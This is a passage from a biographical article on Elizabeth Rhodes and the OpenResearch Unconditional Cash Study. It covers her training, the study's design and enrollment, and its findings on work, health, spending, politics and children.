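# Elizabeth Rhodes, Research Director of OpenResearch's Unconditional Cash Study

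## Education at Michigan, research in Nairobi and the move to Y Combinator (to 2016)

Elizabeth Rhodes is an American social scientist who studies what people do when they receive money with no conditions. Since 2016 she has directed research on cash payments at OpenResearch, a nonprofit that began in 2015 as Y Combinator Research and took its present name in 2020. She is mainly known for its Unconditional Cash Study, a three-year trial with about 3,000 low-income participants in two US states. A recipient group of about 1,000 people got $1,000 a month, and a control group of about 2,000 got $50 a month.

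In *Meet the woman running Sam Altman's universal basic income study*, a 2024 Fortune profile, Hinchliffe and Abrams called the Unconditional Cash Study one of the largest studies on its topic and one of the largest privately funded studies in the United States. Altman, who later became head of the AI company OpenAI, proposed the study when he was president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that funds and advises new companies. Rhodes joined the study from the University of Michigan, where she had just completed a doctorate on health and education services in the slums of Nairobi. She had also contributed to two papers on guaranteed income.

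### Cash transfers and how researchers test them

The term "universal basic income" in the Fortune headline fits the study only loosely. An unconditional cash transfer is any payment, one-off or regular, that comes without rules on how people spend it or what they must do to get it. A universal basic income is a regular unconditional payment to everyone in a population, whatever their income. A guaranteed income is also regular and unconditional, but it goes to a chosen group, usually people on low incomes.

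*Estimation of Potential Deaths Averted From Hypothetical US Income Support Policies*, a modeling paper, includes a universal basic income of $1,000 a month for every working-age adult and a guaranteed income of $500 a month only for adults with household incomes under $100,000 a year. OpenResearch gave its recipients $1,000 a month but chose them from among low-income people, so its study tested a guaranteed income. In the slides *Basic Income Project*, Rhodes (2017) used the broader category of unconditional cash transfers and described a trial of how people respond to the extra income.

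In a randomized controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people to receive a treatment, much less of it, or none. The groups therefore start out alike on average, so researchers can attribute later average differences between them to the treatment.

This method has a weakness when used to study a universal policy. If every adult in a city got $1,000 a month, rents and wages there might shift, but a thousand recipients spread over two states are too few to shift them. *Effects of guaranteed basic income interventions on poverty‐related outcomes in high‐income countries*, a 2024 systematic review, similarly cautions that time-limited trials with dispersed participants give no information about long-term or community-wide effects.

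### Georgetown, Michigan and Nairobi

Rhodes earned a BA in government and economics from Georgetown University, according to *Elizabeth Rhodes*, a short biography from the Stanford Center on Poverty and Inequality. She then earned a master of social work and a joint PhD in social work and political science from the University of Michigan.

The joint doctorate is an unusual degree. Social work is a profession as well as an academic field, and its schools mostly train people to help families, run services and press for policy changes. Michigan's program requires doctoral students to master both social work and a social science, which takes five years or more. *Joint PhD Social Work and Social Science*, a 2017 anniversary booklet from the University of Michigan School of Social Work, traces the program to 1957, when the Russell Sage Foundation gave $250,000 to set it up. At first, students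 could pair social work with economics, psychology or sociology. The university added political science in 1966 and anthropology in 1981.

Pinghui Wu, one of the students in the booklet, said economics gave her the tools to answer her questions and social work kept her "rooted to the population I'm concerned about". Taha Rauf, who combined social work and political science as Rhodes did, had worked on ethnic politics, the distribution of public goods and the returns to microfinance. Rhodes's topic also concerned both politics and services for the poor.

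Her dissertation was titled "The Micro-Dynamics of Health and Education Provision in the Slums of Nairobi". The University of Michigan School of Social Work (2016) announced her successful defense on January 13, 2016. Her biographies describe the same research using the phrase "informal settlements", a common term for neighborhoods that grew up without official planning or secure title to the land. Business Insider's 2016 feature on Altman, *The inside story of one man's mission*, described the subject more broadly as relieving poverty in East Africa. Cash payments do not appear in the dissertation's title or in the biographies' accounts of the Nairobi work.

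Four Michigan professors sat on the committee, two from each side of the degree:

- Trina Shanks, co-chair, is a professor of social work. University of Michigan Poverty Solutions' *Trina R. Shanks* lists her interests as the effects of poverty and wealth on children, community development, and policies that help families build up savings and other assets.
- Anne Pitcher, co-chair, is a political scientist who works on African politics and economic reform.
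- Luke Shaefer studies poverty and social policy in the United States. In 2015 he and the sociologist Kathryn Edin published *$2 a Day*, a book on American families with almost no cash income.
- Pauline Luong is a political scientist who specializes in Central Asia.

Shaefer matters most for what came later, because he and Rhodes had already published together on cash.

### The case for a negative income tax

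The biographies also list workforce development and antipoverty strategies as her research interests. She was working on antipoverty policy at least four years before Altman advertised for a researcher. *Why Social Workers Should Consider a Negative Income Tax* (Wiederspan, Rhodes and Shaefer, 2012), presented at a social work conference in Washington in January 2012, argued that the United States could replace much of its welfare system with a guaranteed income at little or no extra cost. Rhodes and Jessica Wiederspan were doctoral candidates at the time, and Shaefer was an assistant professor.

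A negative income tax is a guaranteed income that shrinks as a family earns more. The government sets a guarantee, G, which a family with no earnings gets in full, and a rate, t, at which it withdraws the payment as earnings, E, go up:

payment = G − t × E, until the payment reaches zero at E = G ÷ t

Suppose the guarantee is $12,000 a year. At a rate of 50 percent, a family that earns $10,000 gets a payment of $7,000 and has $17,000 in all, and payments stop once earnings reach $24,000. At 66 percent, the same family gets $5,400, and payments stop at about $18,200. The lower rate gives people more reason to work, since they keep more of each dollar they earn, but it costs more because families with higher incomes also get payments.

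Wiederspan, Rhodes and Shaefer set out to compare the cost with existing federal spending on means-tested programs, which are open only to people below a certain income. They took family incomes for 2004 and 2009 from the Survey of Income and Program Participation, a large federal household survey. They then subtracted what families received from two programs that the new tax would replace: Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, the main cash welfare program for families with children, and Supplemental Security Income, which supports poor people who are elderly or disabled.

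They then calculated how much money each family would need to reach 75, 100, 133 and 150 percent of the poverty line. They weighted the sample to represent the whole country and added up the amounts. A scheme that paid families exactly this shortfall would reduce their payments by a dollar for every dollar they earned, so the total is only a starting point for estimating the cost of a workable scheme. They also simulated versions of the tax with various withdrawal rates, and assumed that recipients would cut back their work somewhat more than earlier research suggested.

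With the guarantee at the poverty line and a rate of 50 or 66 percent, they estimated that the tax would have cost considerably less in 2004 than the government spent on means-tested programs in fiscal year 2007. Poverty was much higher in 2009, but the estimated cost for that year was still well below the 2007 spending at the 66 percent rate and only $40 million above it at the 50 percent rate. This was a fairly hard test because it compared the cost in a recession year with spending from before the recession.

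Wiederspan and colleagues based their argument partly on cost, but they also gave four reasons why social workers might prefer the tax to the existing system. They thought the existing system left out whole groups of people, was expensive to administer, often kept the poor from more productive activities and reinforced ideas about who deserves help.

The estimate is open to challenge on two points. First, a matching total doesn't show how individual families would fare. The three expected the tax to spread money more evenly among low-income families and to direct more of it to the very poor, and if the total stays the same, some families that now draw on several programs would presumably end up with less. Second, if people cut their hours by more than the model assumes, their earnings fall, their payments rise and the scheme costs more than planned. Much of the evidence on how people change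 their hours came from four randomized trials of negative income taxes that the United States ran between 1968 and 1982, in a quite different labor market. A new trial could measure the response directly, as the Unconditional Cash Study later did for its own payments.

Wiederspan, Rhodes and Shaefer followed with a full article, *Expanding the Discourse on Antipoverty Policy*, in the *Journal of Poverty* in 2015. Shaefer's list of publications marks both of his co-authors as student collaborators. The article again proposes replacing the means-tested safety net, and adds a discussion of the financial and political objections that such a plan would meet. In 2012 the three had judged a negative income tax more feasible than at any time since the 1970s. That looks optimistic now, as Congress enacted nothing of the kind in the years that followed. The analysis was later cited in a discussion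 of how the US might pay for a basic income, with the guarantee at the poverty line and a 50 percent rate, according to the University of Michigan Institute for Social Research's *Shaefer says the US could fund a basic income program*.

### Altman's call and the appointment

On January 27, 2016, two weeks after Michigan's notice of the defense, Altman (2016) used his post *Basic Income* to invite applications to run a US study of basic income, which he defined as "giving people enough money to live on with no strings attached". The post offered one researcher full-time work for five years at Y Combinator Research, with applications due by February 15.

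Altman wanted to know whether people with a basic income would "sit around and play video games" or create new things, whether they would be happy, and whether they would produce more economic value than they received. He left the effect on the overall cost of living outside the study's scope. His rough plan was to pay a group of people for five years, and he was interested in choosing some at random and others because they were "driven and talented" but came from poor backgrounds. Choosing people for their drive would have made it hard to tell how cash affects anyone else. But Altman called himself and his colleagues "far from experts" and said that every part of the plan could change, so whoever took the job would have a large say in shaping the study.

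According to Hinchliffe and Abrams, Rhodes was looking for work when she saw the post and knew little about Altman, Y Combinator or Silicon Valley. They describe her as still finishing her PhD, but she had already defended it according to the university's date. Formalities may have remained, since the World Government Summit, where she was a speaker in 2017, gives only the year 2016 for the degree.

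Y Combinator announced her appointment as research director on May 31, 2016. More than 1,000 people had applied, including tenured professors from Oxford, Columbia and Harvard, according to *Moving Forward on Basic Income* (Altman, 2016), a post that Altman signed with Rhodes and his colleague Matt Krisiloff. The figure comes from the employer, and the news reports that repeated it add no independent count. The post said she was chosen for "her aptitude and her ambition". In the January call, Altman had said that he cared more about a candidate's potential than about their past, which may help explain why a new PhD was chosen over tenured professors.

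Altman's announcement mentioned the Nairobi research but left out the papers on the negative income tax, which bore more directly on the job. Reporters did much the same. Fortune (2016) introduced Rhodes by her degree and her work in Nairobi, and Rowe (2016), in *Y Combinator to Initiate Pilot Study of Basic Income Project*, wrote that her joint PhD made her stand out. The University of Michigan School of Social Work (2016) posted a notice on June 1 listing five articles that had cited her.

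NextShark's *Y-Combinator’s Basic Income Experiment Will Pay the Rent for Lucky Oakland Residents* quoted what Rhodes had told CNNMoney about the job: "It's a new idea; it's still somewhat obscure." Eight years later she told Hinchliffe and Abrams that no one had been talking about it at the time. Both remarks slightly overstate how new or obscure the idea was. Finland and cities in the Netherlands had announced experiments in 2015, as Business Insider reported, and Rhodes herself had been writing about guaranteed income since at least 2012. However, a privately funded American trial of the size Altman had in mind was new, and nobody at Y Combinator had run one. Y Combinator therefore announced in May that it would run a short pilot in Oakland, California, before the main study, to work out how to choose participants, pay them and collect data.

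## Designing and launching the cash study (2016 to 2020)

The full study's first $1,000 payments went out in November 2020, almost four and a half years after Y Combinator announced Rhodes's appointment. In that time she and a growing team had to test their methods, decide who could take part, raise the money and get approval from ethics boards. They also had to make sure the cash wouldn't cause poor families to lose benefits they already had.

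In her June 2017 slides, Rhodes argued for the study by citing changes in the labor market, a rise in deep poverty, and a safety net that could not meet current or future needs. She expanded on this in *The California experiment*, her chapter in the 2018 book *It's Basic Income*. She argued that people who struggle to get through the month can't invest in training or take risks that people with family money take for granted. She also called existing programs complex and costly to run, much as she had in 2012.

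*Design for “The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers”*, a later plan by Vivalt, Bartik and colleagues, including Rhodes, makes the milder claim that the official poverty rate had barely changed despite decades of growth. Both claims can be true, since deep poverty can rise while the overall rate stays flat. Rhodes's chapter is openly hopeful about basic income, and she called the project "the first step toward defining a new social contract". The team later registered its planned analyses publicly, which limits how much anyone's hopes could shape the findings.

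### Oakland and the feasibility studies

Altman gave two reasons for starting in Oakland: the city had both concentrated wealth and considerable inequality, and it was close to where the team lived. His announcement mentioned contact with city officials. But Rhodes said that the team had picked the city only about a week before the announcement and hadn't spoken to any member of the city council, in an interview with Knibbs (2016) for *Can a Bay Area Startup Incubator Reinvent Income?*

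In the pilot, Rhodes expected to pay fewer than 100 people $1,000 to $2,000 a month for six months to a year. She told Knibbs that she couldn't use it to answer research questions, since few people would quit a job for a few months of cash. She wanted to try out procedures and learn whether the money could harm people, for example if relatives pressed them for loans. The team would adjust the pilot as it went, so none of its data would go into the main study.

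The pilot began in September 2016 and paid recipients $1,500 to $2,000 a month, according to Futurism's *Y Combinator’s Basic Income Experiment Is off to a Slow Start*. Futurism put the number of recipients at "a few dozen", but the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN, 2018) reported that the pilot had aimed for about 100 people and enrolled fewer than ten. BIEN's figure is more convincing because its report also explains the low enrollment. Programs for people on low incomes could count the payments as income and cut their support, and the researchers struggled to prevent this.

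OpenResearch dates its feasibility studies to 2016 through 2018. Vivalt and colleagues report that more than 90 percent of people answered the monthly surveys throughout the pilots. Trial mailings showed that commercial data on age and income made it cheaper to find eligible people.

### The 2017 proposal and what changed

The team expected to move quickly. In February 2017 Krisiloff (2017) wrote in *Hiring for Basic Income* that it was "closing in on a final design", and in June Rhodes said in her slides that the study would launch within a year. In September she announced a full proposal in a post, *Basic Income Research Proposal*. She hoped to begin in early 2018, according to BIEN (2017).

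The proposal already had the group sizes and monthly amounts of the final study, though the control group's $50 was still tentative. It limited participants to ages 21 to 40. BIEN reported that the team also excluded people with higher incomes, because it expected extra money to change little for them and because most basic income plans would tax the payment back. BIEN also reported that the team decided against paying everyone in one place because of the cost, though doing so might have shown effects on local prices and wages. In a trial that compares whole towns, each town counts as roughly one observation, however many people live there. A thousand recipients in a few towns would therefore give far weaker evidence than a thousand scattered individuals, and the team couldn't afford enough towns to make up for it.

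Several other features changed before launch:

| | September 2017 proposal | Final design |
|---|---|---|
| Income limit | Below the area median | Household income up to 300 percent of the federal poverty level |
| Length of payments | Three to five years | Three years |
| Places | Two states, not yet announced | Ten counties in Texas and nine in Illinois |
| Ethics approval | Stanford | The University of Toronto and Advarra, a private review company |
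| First full payments | Hoped for in 2018 | November 2020 |

In June 2017 Rhodes had planned to guarantee a small subgroup the money for five years, but the fixed three-year term ruled this out. Comparing that subgroup with the others could have shown whether people make different choices, such as going back to college, when they know the money will last longer.

### Money, approvals and benefits

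By August 2018, the study's start had slipped to 2019. Watterson (2018) listed the causes in *Y Combinator Hits Bumps along the Way to Testing Universal Basic Income*: the study would not begin until it was fully funded, it needed approval from ethics boards at Stanford and Michigan, and the team had to work out how the payments would affect taxes and benefits.

Futurism put the estimated cost at $60 million, with 75 percent, or $45 million, going to participants. Paying 1,000 people $1,000 and 2,000 people $50 each month costs $1.1 million a month, or $39.6 million over three years. The remaining $5.4 million would have paid about 200 recipients for two more years, which fits the small five-year group in Rhodes's slides.

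The researchers needed several solutions to the benefits problem from Oakland. Two nonprofits, one in each state, made the payments as gifts, so participants owed no income tax on them. According to *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024), some of the researchers worked with the nonprofits and state representatives in Illinois to pass SB 1735. The law protected participants' food stamps, cash welfare, child care assistance, energy assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

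Texas protected only Medicaid and energy assistance. A Texas recipient on food stamps could therefore lose some of them and gain less than $1,000 a month overall. Vivalt and colleagues note that Texas benefits are less generous and harder to qualify for, so participants there generally had less to lose.

The team found no safe solution for some benefits, so it excluded anyone who received federal disability benefits or lived in public or subsidized housing, and anyone whose household included someone on Supplemental Security Income. People who lose these benefits may need years to get them back, and Vivalt and colleagues feared permanent harm. Because of the exclusion, the study can't show how cash affects some of the poorest Americans.

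### Choosing and enrolling 3,000 people

In an interview with Onello for *Can Unconditional Cash Transfers Help Reduce Poverty?*, Rhodes said the team chose ages 21 to 40 because people that age are more likely to have children and to be making decisions about careers and moving. The Texas counties included the Dallas area, and the Illinois counties included the Chicago area. Rhodes said Illinois has the more generous safety net, so the study covered two quite different policy settings.

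The 19th (2024) overstated the case when it called the participants a representative sample of young low-income Americans. To save money, the team recruited heavily in big cities, so 53 percent of participants lived in large urban counties, compared with about 28 percent of eligible households nationally. Another 18 percent lived in suburban counties, about half the national share. The team also deliberately recruited more people from the lowest income group.

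Recruitment and enrollment went through several stages, which Vivalt and colleagues describe in detail.

The nonprofits mailed invitations to 1,138,130 addresses, offering "$50 or more" a month for three years. They sent 69 percent of the letters to people who looked eligible in commercial data and the rest at random, to reach people whose records were outdated or missing. The eligibility survey was completed by 38,823 people, about 3 percent of the number of addresses, and 12,745 of them qualified. The letters brought in 87 percent of the eventual participants. Another 12 percent came through an app for checking food stamp balances, and 1 percent through Facebook and Instagram.

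Because the response rate was so low, the people who answered might have differed from those who didn't. The participants closely matched census data on most measures, though they were slightly more likely to rent, to have a college degree and to be female. Census data can't show whether they were also more trusting or more in need of cash.

The team first used a lottery, with quotas for race and income, to decide which eligible people to invite into the study. It placed 9,504 of those not invited in a separate comparison group that would get neither payments nor surveys, and 5,266 of them agreed to share government records. By comparing them with the control group, the researchers could check whether the control group's $50 a month and regular surveys changed people's behavior.

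Interviewers from the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center began enrolling people in person in October 2019. According to the University of Michigan's *Basic Income Study*, the plan was to approach about 3,500 households to get 3,000 participants. Fewer people joined than the team expected, partly because of the pandemic. By March 14, 2020, the interviewers had enrolled 1,317 people. The university then halted all in-person research, and enrollment stopped for about six weeks. The interviewers resumed by telephone in late April and enrolled the remaining 1,683 people by October 6.

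After the switch to telephone, interviewers could ask nearly all the same questions, but they couldn't measure blood pressure, height or weight, or run the cognitive tests. More than half the participants therefore started the study without these measurements.

In October 2020 the team used a second random draw to assign participants to the recipient and control groups. A computer sorted most of them into sets of three similar people, then picked one person from each set to receive $1,000 a month. Participants who knew each other went into the same group, so that recipients and control participants wouldn't compare their experiences. The team also rejected any draw that left the two groups too different on important measures. Rhodes told Onello that they balanced the groups by whether people had enrolled before or after the pandemic began.

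### The payments and the control group

Payments at the new rates ran from November 2020 to October 2023. Each recipient got $950 a month more than a control participant, or $34,200 over 36 months. Participants reported an average household income of about $29,900 for 2019, so the $12,000 a year paid to recipients raised it by about 40 percent.

The control group's $50 was mainly meant to keep people in the study. Vivalt and colleagues knew that the negative income tax trials of the 1970s had suffered because people dropped out of the treatment and control groups at different rates, which can make two groups that began alike differ by the end. Participants got the monthly money even if they ignored every survey, and they earned separate fees for answering.

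The small payment also let the team offer everyone the same deal. Interviewers said that the program would set each person's amount at random, but not that some people would get $1,000. People in the control group were therefore less likely to realize that they had missed out, and nobody joined in the hope of getting the larger sum. Everyone received $50 a month from enrollment until the second draw, about a year for the earliest participants. During that time the team sent monthly surveys and learned who tended to stop answering.

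### Criticism of the pace

Hinchliffe and Abrams report that some people criticized the study for moving too slowly. Rhodes replied that the team had done "sort of the opposite of 'move fast'". She said they had taken time to work through possible problems in advance, not gone slowly for its own sake.

The benefits problem supports her answer. If the team had scaled up the Oakland pilot in 2017 without solving it, hundreds of families might have lost benefits. But caution explains only part of the delay. More than three years passed between her appointment and the first enrollment, and the team spent some of that time on fundraising and approvals. The pandemic stopped enrollment for only about six weeks. The delay also affected the research because the study's first year fell in the middle of the pandemic. A launch in early 2018 would have allowed about two years of payments before it.

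### Rhodes and her collaborators

Four academics joined Rhodes as principal investigators for the study's statistical work, and OpenResearch describes their fields:

- Eva Vivalt is an economist at the University of Toronto who works on statistical methods, development economics and public policy.
- Alexander Bartik, an economist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, studies labor markets and public finance.
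- David Broockman is a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and uses field experiments to study how people make decisions.
- Sarah Miller, an economist at the University of Michigan, researches the links between physical and financial health.

OpenResearch lists Sandra Smith of Harvard and Jessica Wiederspan as additional principal investigators for the in-depth interviews. Wiederspan wrote about the negative income tax with Rhodes and Luke Shaefer, who is one of the study's advisers.

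Patrick Krause, who led data management at OpenResearch, had previously worked in market research, construction and winemaking. Vivalt and colleagues thanked him in July 2024 for helping to run the project and listed him as an author in their 2025 revision. Avicenna Research built the phone app participants used to record how they spent their days, and the University of Chicago's Inclusive Economy Lab also supported the project.

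Rhodes directed the whole project and presented its design in 2017. The academics seem to have divided the analysis by subject. Vivalt is listed first on the plan for employment outcomes. Miller, Bartik and colleagues wrote the plan for health, and Rhodes, Bartik and colleagues wrote the plan for psychosocial outcomes, *Design for “The causal effects of basic income”*. The names after the first are in alphabetical order on each plan, so the first author presumably led that part. All five names appear on all three plans, so it is hard to credit any one of them with a particular design choice.

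### From Y Combinator Research to OpenResearch

Y Combinator Research changed its name to OpenResearch after Altman moved to OpenAI, according to Hinchliffe and Abrams. OpenResearch describes itself as independent of Y Combinator and has also housed projects by the computer scientists Alan Kay and Bret Victor.

In 2016 Rhodes told Knibbs that the research nonprofit was paying for the whole pilot with money originally from Y Combinator. For the full study, she explained in Texas Standard's *$1,000-a-month pilot in Texas and Illinois shows mixed results for low-income families*, private donors paid for the cash transfers and several foundations funded the research. The National Science Foundation, a federal agency, also gave a grant. Altman and OpenAI contributed more than $24 million, according to The 19th. Three years of payments alone cost about $39.6 million, so a good part of the money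 probably came from others.

OpenResearch is a separate organization from OpenAI, though their similar names and Altman's role in both make them easy to confuse. The 19th describes it as run independently of Altman and OpenAI. In early 2024, Hinchliffe and Abrams reported that Altman was still its chair, and Rhodes told them he had "given us total independence". OpenResearch's website now lists him only as a board member, alongside Rhodes and chief operating officer Chris Clark.

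Rhodes's assurance is some evidence, but she was speaking about a major donor who chaired her organization's board. The study's setup is stronger evidence because outside nonprofits made the payments, a university center ran the main surveys, and the four academics who shared the analysis with her worked at universities.

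## Running the study and publishing its results (2020 to 2026)

Once the $1,000 payments began in November 2020, the team's main task was to keep 3,000 people answering questions for three years. Rhodes oversaw this work as research director, and OpenResearch's *Research organization with a startup mentality* names her as the study's leader.

### Three years of data

University of Michigan interviewers questioned participants before the larger payments began and again after about 18 and 30 months. The last round ended in August 2023, before the final payment, because the researchers didn't want to pick up changes people made as they prepared for the money to stop. Vivalt and colleagues report response rates of 97 percent at 18 months and 96 percent at 30 months. Participants also got $10 for each short monthly survey they completed online. In the first year 98 percent completed at least one,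 and in the third year 94 percent did.

Participants used the phone app to fill in a calendar of everything they had done on one randomly chosen weekday and one weekend day, and were paid $5 for each day. OpenResearch's *Unconditional Cash Study*, the project's main web page, also lists food diaries, games that measured patience and self-control, linked bank accounts, and blood samples near the end of the payments. Interviewers spoke six times with 156 randomly selected participants about their decisions and why their circumstances changed.

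The team also asked permission to use official records on earnings, education, credit, health care, crime and voting. By the end, 87.5 percent of participants had agreed. The earnings records came from the state unemployment insurance agencies, which collect wage reports from employers every quarter. But participants did not have to give a full Social Security number, and the team could match only 71 percent of consenting participants in Illinois and 73 percent in Texas. The earnings records therefore cover a little under two-thirds of the sample.

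Recipients and control participants also dropped out at similar rates, differing by 1.7 percentage points at 18 months and 3.2 points at 30 months. The gap averaged 6 points for the time diaries, which makes them somewhat weaker evidence.

For each outcome, the researchers estimated an equation of this form:

outcome = α + β × treated + γ × baseline characteristics + error

"Treated" is 1 for recipients and 0 for control participants, so β is the average effect of getting an extra $950 a month. The baseline characteristics make the estimate more precise. For the long surveys, the team gave the 2023 answers 70 percent of the weight and the 2022 answers 30 percent. It had registered these weights in advance, and it favored the later answers partly because it was most interested in effects that build up over time.

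Anyone who tests hundreds of outcomes will, by chance alone, find some that seem to change. The team therefore combined related questions into indexes and applied a correction that limits the share of false positives. An effect that fails this correction may still be real, but the evidence for it is weak.

### Work and earnings

The first results came out in July 2024, in two working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a nonprofit that circulates economists' papers for comment. The employment paper is about how people change their work when they get payments that don't fall as they earn more, which the negative income tax trials couldn't show.

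The team revised the paper in January 2026. The table gives the paper's latest estimates of the difference between recipients and control participants, with standard errors in parentheses. As a rough guide, the range within two standard errors of an estimate has a 95 percent chance of including the true effect.

| Effect on recipients | Surveys | State earnings records | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
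| Wages and salaries per year | −$1,300 ($800) | −$1,700 ($900) | −$1,600 ($900) |
| Share of people working, in percentage points | −2.3 (1.2) | −6.6 (2.0) | −4.1 (1.7) |
| Hours worked per week | −1.3 (0.6) | not recorded | not recorded |

Vivalt and colleagues prefer the combined figures. They estimate that recipients' total income, including smaller sources but excluding the transfers, was about $1,800 a year, or 5.4 percent, lower than the control group's. The drop in the share of people working is plausibly between about 1 and 7 percentage points. The estimate for wages is less certain because its range just includes zero.

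According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, 58 percent of recipients had a job when they enrolled and 72 percent had one by the end. In the control group, employment rose from 59 to 74 percent. Many people had enrolled during the pandemic, when unemployment was high, so employment recovered in both groups, but the payments slowed the recovery among recipients.

Partners cut their hours by about as much as the participants did. The $1,800 loss in individual income equals about 16 cents for each dollar of the extra $11,400 received a year. The team estimates the loss for the whole household at about 28 cents per dollar. People used the extra time mainly for leisure.

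The clearest disappointment was that Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement across 35 measures of job quality, despite a common hope that cash lets people wait for better work. Average wages were 13 cents an hour lower among recipients who worked, and the researchers could rule out a gain of more than 58 cents. Recipients did change how they searched. They were more likely to look for a job but sent about 0.8 fewer applications over three months than the control group's average of 5.5. One recipient, whom OpenResearch calls Jessie, described being "in a position for once to be picky". Recipients' periods without work also lasted 0.8 months longer than the control group's average of 7.8 months.

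Recipients were also more likely to report a disability, at a rate 4.2 percentage points above the control group's 31 percent. They may have received more diagnoses because they saw doctors more often, or people who worked less may have become more likely to think of themselves as disabled. The difference was no longer significant at 30 months.

OpenResearch's own account gives more prominence to plans and goals. On its study page, OpenResearch reports that recipients were 14 percent more likely to have pursued education or job training in the final year, and that Black recipients were 26 percent more likely than Black control participants to report ever having started or helped to start a business by year three. In the employment paper, the team found that recipients were more interested in starting a business but found no significant increase in the number who did, though a rise of up to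 2.5 percentage points remains possible. The new businesses were small, such as printing T-shirts or running a vending machine. College records showed no significant overall effect on enrollment or degrees. The two accounts are consistent, because OpenResearch's education figure includes job training and its business figure covers only Black participants. The full-sample results are more important for judging the program as a whole.

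The estimates in the employment paper also changed between versions. OpenResearch's page *NBER Working Paper* preserves the July 2024 abstract, which reported that income fell by $1,500 and the share of people working fell by 2 percentage points. The estimate for hours has barely changed since then, but the effect on employment is now twice as large. The survey estimate is still only 2.3 points, so most of the increase probably comes from relying more on the state records. OpenResearch's study page still gives the 2-point figure.

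### Health

In *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024), Miller, Rhodes and colleagues asked whether more money makes people healthier or whether rich people are healthier for other reasons. Participants' access to care had plenty of room to improve when they enrolled, since 29 percent had no health insurance and 27 percent said they had skipped care because of the cost.

In the first year, recipients reported much less stress and psychological distress than the control group and had less trouble affording food. The mental health benefit had disappeared by the second year, and the food benefit by the end of the program. Over all three years combined, the team could rule out a mental health gain of more than 0.03 standard deviations, which is tiny compared with how much people typically differ from the average.

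The increase in medical care lasted longer. Recipients spent about $20 more a month on it, and Miller and colleagues found that they used hospitals, emergency departments and dentists more. Their physical health did not measurably improve, and the researchers could rule out gains of more than 0.02 standard deviations on their index of physical health and more than 0.01 on an index of clinical measures such as blood sugar and cholesterol.

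The team had also surveyed experts about what the payments would do. On average, the experts predicted bigger improvements in self-reported health, medical care and exercise than were consistent with the data. The researchers were surprised that recipients used more care without reporting that care had become easier to get or afford.

Some of these null results are much more informative than others. The estimate for deaths is too imprecise to rule out a 79 percent reduction. Participants averaged about 30 years old, and three years is a short time for illness to develop or recede at that age. The early relief from stress coincided with the worst year of the pandemic. It may have faded because recipients got used to the money or because the money mattered most during the emergency, and a single trial can't easily separate these explanations.

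The team revised this paper too in January 2026. Sarah Miller's *New Research* page lists it as "revise and resubmit" at the *American Economic Review*, meaning the journal has asked for changes before deciding whether to publish it.

### Spending and household finances

In August 2024, Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues published *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*, which examined how recipients used the money. Recipients' households spent at least $300 a month more than control households, with the largest increases in spending on housing, food and cars. Recipients also moved house more often.

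About 28 cents of each extra dollar made up for lower household earnings, and about 30 cents appeared as higher spending. Savings rose slightly, but so did debt, which left net worth almost unchanged. That leaves more than 40 cents unexplained, most likely because people forget purchases when they answer surveys. Even the main federal survey of household spending captures only about 73 percent of comparable spending in the national accounts. After adjusting for this, Bartik and colleagues estimate that recipients spent 44 to 55 cents of each dollar on goods and services they used up quickly, and 21 to 26 cents on longer-lasting goods.

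The lack of savings conflicts with a standard economic model in which people save much of a temporary windfall and spend it gradually over the following years. Participants knew the payments would stop after three years, yet they spent most of the money as it came in. The estimate for net worth is imprecise, however, and in their employment paper Vivalt and colleagues allow for anything from a $2,000 loss to a $5,000 gain over the whole program. Even a $5,000 gain would be only about 15 percent of the extra $34,200 each recipient got.

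Credit scores improved, but late payments, bankruptcies and foreclosures did not change. Like stress, people's own sense of their finances clearly improved in the first year, but the improvement later faded.

### Political attitudes

Richer Americans vote more often and hold more conservative views on economic policy. In December 2024, Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues released *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, a test of whether income itself causes these differences.

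The payments had no detectable effect on voting or other political participation, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the turnout gap between people with different incomes. Recipients did not become noticeably more conservative on economic policy either, and the researchers could again rule out a change as large as the usual association between income and these views. Trust in government, polarization and support for democracy also stayed the same. Recipients did feel slightly warmer toward their own racial group, other racial groups and some politicians. Broockman and colleagues suggest that a better mood may have carried over to how recipients felt about unrelated subjects.

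More surprisingly, although recipients worked less on average, there was some evidence that they considered work more important, even as a condition for getting government help. OpenResearch concludes that they cut their hours for reasons other than valuing work less. That is a reasonable reading, though the evidence for the change in attitude is tentative.

The payments were private gifts, so participants had no reason to credit the government for them. Studies of government payments have found political effects that this trial did not, so its political findings may not apply to a public program.

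### Rural areas, parents and children

OpenResearch followed with a more exploratory report, *Cash Transfers in Rural America*, in June 2025. In her interview with Onello, Rhodes said that evictions had fallen in rural areas and that the reductions in material hardship were concentrated there. The reductions in dangerous drinking and in the use of painkillers without a prescription were also concentrated there. She warned against reading too much into these differences. Only a small part of the sample was rural, which supports her caution.

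More than half the participants had children at home when they enrolled. In July 2025, Krause, Rhodes and colleagues published *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children*, which examined how the money affected these families. Parents who received $1,000 a month spent more on their children and reported supervising them more closely. The improvements in parenting were largest among the poorest parents, who also used more and better child care outside the family.

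But the same parents reported more developmental difficulties and stress in their children than control parents did. Krause and colleagues suggest that parents who watched their children more closely may have noticed more problems. The summary on OpenResearch's study page omits the unfavorable result and says only that children's behavior did not measurably improve. School records showed no meaningful effect on most educational outcomes. The payments had no effect on pregnancies or births.

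On the same day, OpenResearch released a working paper based on six rounds of interviews with 117 parents. *Buying Back Time* describes four ways in which cash helped parents to be present for their children:

- They worried less about money, which left them more attention for their children.
- They had more control over their working hours.
- They took better care of themselves.
- They could pay for things to do together.

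A father whom OpenResearch calls Max, for example, spoke of being at his children's school instead of "working 12-hour shifts".

These accounts are hard to reconcile with the time-use data, in which Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small average increases in time spent on child care. In the surveys, the relief from stress that parents described also faded after the first year. Both kinds of evidence could still be right, because some parents may have gained a lot of time while others gained none, and a parent can be more attentive without spending more hours on child care. The interviews are good evidence of how cash can help a family, but they can't show how often it does, for which the surveys and diaries are better evidence.

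### Rhodes's part in the papers

Rhodes is a co-author of all five NBER papers, and her name comes second on each:

| Subject | Authors, in order | First released |
|---|---|---|
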